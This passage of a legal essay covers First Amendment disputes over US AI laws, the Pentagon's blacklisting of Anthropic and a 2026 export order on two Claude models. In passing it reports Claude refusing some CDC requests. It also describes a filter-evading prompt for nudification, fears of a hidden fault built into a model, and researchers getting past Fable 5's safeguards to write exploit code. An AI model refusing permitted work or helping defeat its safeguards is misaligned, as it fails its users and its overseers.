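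The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed one of the briefs supporting California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. Barthold and other critics of AI regulation rely on the public's interest in receiving information. Here that interest favours the regulation, because a reader deciding whether to trust a model's medical advice could use a summary of its training data.

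### What this means for safety disclosures

California's SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed after vetoing SB 1047, requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Under Bernal's approach, a state defending either law would first have to show that the disclosures are commercial speech, and then that it required no more disclosure than it needed.

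The requirement to publish a safety framework should be the easier part to defend. In the 2024 social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already had, but it objected to making them report on politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen. A company that publishes its rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release is stating a fact about how it works.

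Risk assessment requirements are more vulnerable. Another California law required online services to report on the dangers their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit treated these reports as compelled speech, even though companies had to show them only to state officials, and applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. A developer could argue that SB 53 also requires it to give opinions, on a question that experts dispute at least as much as they dispute the risks of glyphosate.

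The comparison has limits. The glyphosate warning presented the state's conclusion as the seller's own, but a developer that thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible can write that in its own assessment. The children's law also required companies to judge other people's speech, whereas whether a thief could copy a model's weights is a computer security question that requires no view about what anyone should read. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect them to a product, and to avoid imposing the government's own framing. A requirement to publish test results follows this advice better than a requirement to discuss "catastrophic risk" in general.

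### Election deepfakes

Unlike disclosure laws, which require additional speech, laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) forbid some speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video in which an AI imitation of her voice said she was "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk shared it, and Governor Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. That September Newsom signed AB 2839, which let people sue anyone who knowingly distributed deceptive election material in the 120 days before a vote. A parody was lawful if it carried a label at least as large as the largest text in the video.

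Kohls sued the same day. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law. He applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on what a video showed, and he thought critics could answer a misleading video with their own speech. The required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen and obscured the joke. Mendez described most of the law as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down permanently.

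A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election posts. The judge held that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

Minnesota's own election-deepfake law is still in force. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), it covers a person who knows or reasonably should know that an item is a deepfake and spreads it within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to suspend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place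 During Lawsuit* (2026), Franson had waited 16 months to request the suspension, which undercut any claim of urgency. The judges didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, so their decision doesn't conflict with Mendez's.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota has since passed the law that comes closest to regulating an AI tool directly. In February 2026, three women told legislators that a man they trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them, and one said he had done it to more than 80 others using ordinary photographs. By one estimate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after xAI introduced an editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The legislature passed its ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s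 AI nudification ban* (2026).

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting a user "nudify" an image. This means adding an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to an identifiable individual. The Act puts no duty on the user who requests the image. Other Minnesota and federal laws already cover people who spread such images.

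An owner can also violate the Act without knowing or intending it. Suppose a company forbids nudification and blocks thousands of attempts, but a teenager finds a wording that gets past the filter and alters a classmate's school photo. The company has broken the law, even if the teenager deletes the picture without showing it to anyone. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand such pictures could cost the company up to $500 million. The person in the picture can also sue.

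The Act exempts software that requires a user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial and individual skill and judgment by a human creator. The exemption therefore protects an artist who spends hours altering a photograph by hand, as well as the company that sold her the software. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if she spent those hours revising a prompt.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It called the Act "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being, so xAI argued that the ban could cover a politician without his shirt. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one of its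 examples, an AI picture of Governors J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The Act makes no exception for art, news or medicine, or for a person who agreed to the picture.

### Is a rule on the tool a rule on the pictures?

xAI cited the Supreme Court's decision on Minnesota's ink tax. The state's answer, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), was that the newspapers in that case were speakers themselves, while xAI only supplies a tool that other people use. Minnesota argued that its law regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature, and cited the rulings on DVD-unlocking software and 3D-printed gun files. On this view the pictures may be speech, but the feature that makes them is no more expressive than a lock pick.

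The exemption for skilled work gives this argument some support, because the same picture is lawful if somebody makes it by hand, so the law can't be purely about content. But anyone judging whether a tool breaks the law has to look at what its pictures show. By contrast, DVD-unlocking software worked the same way whatever film was on the disc, and a gun file produces a gun. The harm Minnesota wants to prevent comes from a picture's subject and from what viewers believe about it. A court will probably call the law content-based, even if it accepts that Grok's image editor is a tool.

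Minnesota also argued that xAI could not assert its users' rights. xAI says that it bans nudification and has sued a customer over it, so the state argued that xAI's interests conflict with those of anyone the law affects. That is true only of users who want pictures xAI already forbids. A user who wants the picture of the sumo wrestlers has the same interest as the company. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway had let Character Technologies assert its users' rights.

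Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares it with an older Minnesota law against spreading private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law under strict scrutiny in 2020 because it covered only intentional, nonconsensual sharing and had seven exemptions for purposes such as medicine and journalism. The ban has none of these limits. Minnesota's lawyers cited the 2020 decision as if it had held that such images have no constitutional protection, but the court had expressly refused to create a new category of unprotected speech.

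The lack of a fault requirement may be the Act's most serious weakness. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court protected booksellers from liability for books they knew nothing about. Minnesota could reply that *Smith* was a criminal case and its own penalties are civil, but in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a civil case, the Court also refused to let states hold publishers liable for defamation without fault. The state also argued that xAI plainly knows how people misuse Grok, since it reports suspending more than 50,000 accounts in 2026. This would be a good argument for penalising companies that ignore a known problem, but it doesn't explain why a company that took every reasonable precaution should pay too.

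Minnesota has a stronger case when it defends the law as a whole. xAI asked the court to block the law entirely, and since *Moody* a challenger who does that has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Sexual images of real children are not protected speech, and the state may ban software from producing them. xAI offered a few examples of harmless pictures but no figures on how many the law would stop. The state could also show why laws against sharing images aren't enough, because more than half of victims never learn who made the images.

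### A pause without reasons

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill (*Order*, 2026). On September 4 he refused a longer injunction, again citing the delay and finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. The law had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

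xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Appeals courts don't usually suspend a state law unless they think the challenger has a fair chance of winning, and this one had been strict about delay in Franson's case eight months earlier. So the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it is no guide to which of its arguments the judges found persuasive. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

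### Colorado and the federal government

The Justice Department has taken an interest in several of these state laws, and on August 18 it filed a statement in the Minnesota case. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no side on the injunction but argued that the state law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

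Colorado's SB 24-205 imposes disclosure and reporting duties on companies that make or use AI systems that help decide matters such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. It also requires these companies to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. xAI challenged the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. In its press release, the department said that the law forces models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias" (Justice Department, 2026).

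The department's legal claim was about equal protection, although its objection sounds like one about free speech. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise the claim as alleging that Colorado both makes developers discriminate by race or sex and permits them to do so in the name of diversity. The department may have chosen this claim for a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join lawsuits about equal protection, whereas the right to free speech belongs to xAI and its users, not to the federal government.

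The administration had raised the First Amendment in an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The objection to disclosures has some support in recent Ninth Circuit cases. The objection about truthful outputs depends on a model's output being somebody's protected speech, which is still in dispute. It also applies poorly to Colorado's law, because a model's score for a loan applicant is part of a lending decision, and regulating that decision is not obviously regulating speech.

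### Disclosure, output and tools

| Law | What it regulates | Result so far | Did a judge decide the free speech question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Disclosure of training data | Injunction refused | Provisionally, in the state's favour |
| California AB 2839 | Output: election deepfakes | Struck down | Yes, against the state |
| Minnesota's election-deepfake law | Output: election deepfakes | Injunction refused because of delay | No |
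| Minnesota H.F. 1606 | A tool that makes nude images | On hold during the appeal | No |

States have clearly lost only once, over a law that resembled traditional censorship because a judge had to decide which political videos people could share. The free speech problem did not depend on a theory of AI, since Kohls was a person mocking a candidate. The disclosure law has done better in court, though under a stricter test than businesses used to face.

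Courts have not settled whether a state may regulate the tool itself, the question that matters most for limits on development. A government defending a cap on computing power would probably repeat Minnesota's argument that a tool is not content. It would have a better case than Minnesota, since a cap doesn't depend on what a model produces.

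## Federal contracts and the blacklisting of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The federal government buys so much software that it can often get a company to change its model by setting contract terms, whereas a state would need a law. Officials can also use that buying power to punish a company they dislike, without restricting AI.

### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy and leaves alone what companies sell to everyone else. Trump's examples of the problem included an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Agencies may now buy only models that meet two principles:

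1. Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. The model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

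A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their buying policies. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork, requiring vendors to supply their usage policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Officials therefore don't have to judge a model's opinions before an agency buys it, but someone handling a complaint may have to decide whether an answer about affirmative action is dogma.

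If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, a law from Congress imposing the neutrality principle on every chatbot in the country would almost certainly be struck down, because the principle names one side's ideas as dogma. The principle is much safer from legal challenge as a condition of purchase. An agency that wants a chatbot to help taxpayers can specify how it talks to them, just as it can tell a printer what to put in a leaflet.

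The order could still affect the public indirectly, because training a model is expensive and a company with only one might retrain it to suit the government. Vendors can avoid this by giving the government's copy different instructions or by selling the government a separate model.

### Buying a product and punishing a supplier

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they wanted federal money for fighting HIV abroad. The Court struck down the requirement because it went beyond the funded programme and made the groups profess a belief as their own. By the same reasoning, an agency could reject a chatbot that lectures taxpayers about diversity, but it could not make the vendor's chief executive renounce diversity.

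Contractors keep some freedom to criticise the government bodies that hire them. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners in public. They ended his contract, and he sued. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from losing work for such criticism. But the government has more leeway with contractors than with ordinary citizens, so judges balance the contractor's speech against the government's need to get the work done.

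### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was content with these terms for some time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

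That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully hold scattered facts about a person that no analyst has time to assemble, but a model could assemble them for everyone. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

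The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time to request an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but a commander might reasonably be reluctant to depend on such assurances. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version.

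Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government then stopped arguing that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic could build a hidden fault into a future model. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Such tests are useful but could miss a hidden fault, and the government conceded that this is true of every supplier's models.

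All this makes a good case for buying a different model. Nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to do that.

### From a deadline to a ban

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Two days later, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

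On February 27 Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

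Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying that they were "very close".

### Two courts

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

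On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the D.C. Circuit's order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

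The final rulings split the same way. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25.

The judges in Washington disagreed partly about the meaning of "manipulate". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines a supply chain risk as a risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a company can manipulate a product openly and with good motives, just by controlling what it does. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts, and she compared the majority's meaning to the way a person manipulates a doorknob, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

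Henderson's reading seems more natural, since the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the majority's reading doesn't clearly distinguish ordinary licence terms from hostile acts. The majority replied that the risk to an operation is the same whatever the supplier's motive. That is a sensible reason to avoid the supplier, but it doesn't show that Congress wanted to treat the supplier like a saboteur.

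Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit because both sides asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Associated Press (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, expected the government to fight her August judgment too. Unless a higher court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider ban on Anthropic is unlawful.

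### Did Anthropic's speech cause the punishment?

Both courts had to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking. They used slightly different wording, but a retaliation claim has three elements:

1. The plaintiff's speech was protected.
2. The government took action against the plaintiff serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking.
3. The speech was a substantial cause of that action.

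Under the version Lin applied, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Anthropic met the first element in both courts. In California, the government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining over pay and benefits as a matter of great public concern. Limits on military AI are of at least as much public concern.

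The second element was also easy to establish. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. The government did not dispute this element in California.

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

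Lin replied, in effect, that the two restrictions were also old. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She relied heavily on Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

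The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's speech or because the company refused a contract term. Anthropic's advocacy and its restrictions were both familiar, while the Pentagon's demand was new, and Amodei refused it in public. The meeting on February 24 supports the government's case, because Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term, not if it kept speaking out. However, Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's complaints to a newspaper, which supports the company's case. Such complaints don't make its software easier to sabotage, so it is hard to see why he listed them unless officials resented them.

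The breadth of the ban is better evidence. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from weapons systems, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to suspend it too, or why the bootmaker should have to change its payroll software. The government admitted that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his order against private dealings with Anthropic.

Katsas read Hegseth's angry post as a complaint about contract terms, while Lin read it as punishment for criticism. Their opinions can be partly reconciled because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The contract dispute could have caused that exclusion, and anger at criticism could have caused the other actions against Anthropic.

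Lin also held that the extra leeway the government has as a customer did not apply, because a customer can stop buying but can't tell other companies whom to deal with, which only a sovereign can do. She added that Anthropic would win even with that leeway, because officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defence, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

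The first of those points is weaker than she suggests, because a military can badly need a tool and still distrust its maker. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon was close to signing a new contract the day after it formally labelled the company a danger.

### Pressure through other companies

Hegseth gave his order to contractors in public, but officials can also pressure a company quietly through its business partners. The Supreme Court first dealt with this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor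 stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned his unsold copies.

The Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the notices. It treated the notices as a prior restraint without the usual safeguards. The publishers could sue although the commission had written only to the people who sold their books.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to financial regulation. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks, urged companies to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Court allowed the NRA's claim to proceed. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to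 persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress the group's views. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Some of the insurance policies that the NRA promoted were illegal in New York. The Court said that Vullo could enforce the law against them, but that their illegality would not excuse using her powers to silence the NRA. Lin cited the decision in Anthropic's case when she rejected the argument that measures against a company's business relationships do not involve speech. The rule has limited value for a plaintiff seeking damages, however. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

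The rule applies only if an official is trying to punish or suppress speech. It would apply if an official privately warned a cloud company to stop hosting a developer who had criticised the President. It would not obviously apply to a warning that the developer's model could break into hospitals, even if the warning sounded like a threat. Anyone who argued that cutting off the model itself suppresses speech would first have to show that the model, or its output, is speech.

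### Speech about AI

Anthropic won in California without having to show that its restrictions on Claude are themselves expressive. Judge Lin protected the company's statements about how the military should use AI, and *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that she left open whether the restrictions are expressive. Umbehr, similarly, could win his case without a ruling that hauling rubbish is speech. Lin also did not reach Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

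Even if the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic on retaliation, a developer could use that ruling to resist a computing cap only if it proved that its own criticism was the reason for the cap. A developer that had never criticised anyone could not do this. Anthropic would need the same kind of proof to challenge the June 2026 export order on two of its models as retaliation.

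## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

The information-tool argument rests partly on a fear that government will take away a model people use to read and write. In June 2026 this happened for 19 days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. That meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a German student in Boston, a bank in Singapore and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

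### Launch, suspension and return

Fable 5 had been available to the general public for three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

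Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26 in a second letter. It let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 this way. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

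It came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic also made four commitments:

1. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
2. It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.
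3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing.

SpeechMap, a project that measures which topics chatbots refuse to discuss, complains in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that there is no public record of what the government demanded and what the company offered. The article was drafted with Claude's help.

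### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that somebody found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much the flaw mattered. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon found it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model.

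Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a few minor software vulnerabilities that many less capable models could also identify. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners. Philip Karn had made a similar argument about encryption code in 1996, and the judge refused to weigh it.

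Anthropic's account is much more detailed than that of the government, which never published its evidence. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the company wanted its product back on sale. A minor demonstration can also be a reasonable cause for alarm. Only the safeguards separate the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, so an official might take a small flaw as a sign of larger ones. Anthropic answers that thousands of hours of testing had found no general way around them, though it admits that somebody will probably find one eventually.

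In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the case for acting on incomplete evidence: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Judge Warren reasoned similarly about *The Progressive*, but the magazine could argue its side before he decided.

Anthropic says the eventual fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often when people are writing and debugging ordinary software.

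### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce normally publishes regulations listing what needs an export licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately and privately requires a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends these letters to semiconductor companies about specific customers, especially those in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

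Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation doesn't obviously cover a Canadian user. The government could correctly reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in a Canadian name. But The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time.

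The order also treated letting someone use a model as exporting it. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and the lawyer receives only the answer. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on Commerce's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote use. This suggests that the House did not think Commerce already had that power.

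To apply the order to foreign nationals inside the United States, the government must rely on the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Seattle shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because the technology itself stays hidden. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release of the model.

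Commerce's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, and the government could cite that accusation against it. Harvard Law Review answers by analogy that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The analogy is good, although distillation may be easier than that kind of reverse engineering. The risk of distillation would also better support a limit on how many questions each customer may ask than a ban on asking any.

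Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which some of the models' answers are exports. Commerce already controls certain software for cyberattacks, along with the information needed to develop or use it. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign customer how to build such software, the explanation might be controlled technology, and the company would clearly have released it. This theory fits the regulations better, but it would not support the order Lutnick made. He did not say which controlled items the models helped anyone to build, and he restricted the models as a whole, including their answers on unrelated subjects such as Canadian property law.

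This theory would also weaken the government's position in a First Amendment case, because a licence that depends on what an answer explains is content-based and so invites strict scrutiny. A ban on all foreign use looks content-neutral, but it depends on the weaker reading of export law.

The order had a much firmer basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving them the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein points out that enforcing that part of the order might have been self-defeating, since some of those employees may have been needed to fix the flaw.

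Commerce could have followed a more regular process and published a control on models with specified abilities, so that every developer knew the limit. The Biden administration had written a rule controlling certain model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Mayer Brown found only one mention of "models" in the regulations' definition of technology, which dates from 1996 or earlier.

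### Published software and the Berman Amendment

American export regulations exempt published software, meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The same exemption covered printed books of encryption code in the 1990s. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it because so many people could use Fable 5.

That seems generous, because customers could use Fable 5 but could not copy it. Anthropic would also be in the awkward position of arguing both that it had released nothing to its customers and that it had published the software to the world. A lawyer may argue both, but the exemption is a much better fit for a company that posts its weights for anyone to download. Export law may therefore restrict open models less than closed ones, even though a company can switch off a closed model in an evening and nobody can recall an open one.

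Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988, after customs officials seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. The amendment limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. It bars presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news, and in 1994 Congress made clear that the exemption covers any format.

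In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly under the amendment, because people use TikTok to exchange videos and other informational materials.

But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, not IEEPA, and the Berman Amendment does not limit that Act. Even under IEEPA, Anthropic's customers would have had trouble using the Berman Amendment's exemption, because the Treasury, which runs the sanctions, applies it only to materials that already exist when somebody trades in them. Customers received answers that Fable 5 generated on request, not its weights, which already existed. Congress could fix this by writing the exemption into export law and extending it to newly generated text, though it would then have to decide what to do about instructions for cyberattacks.

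### Legion's lawsuit

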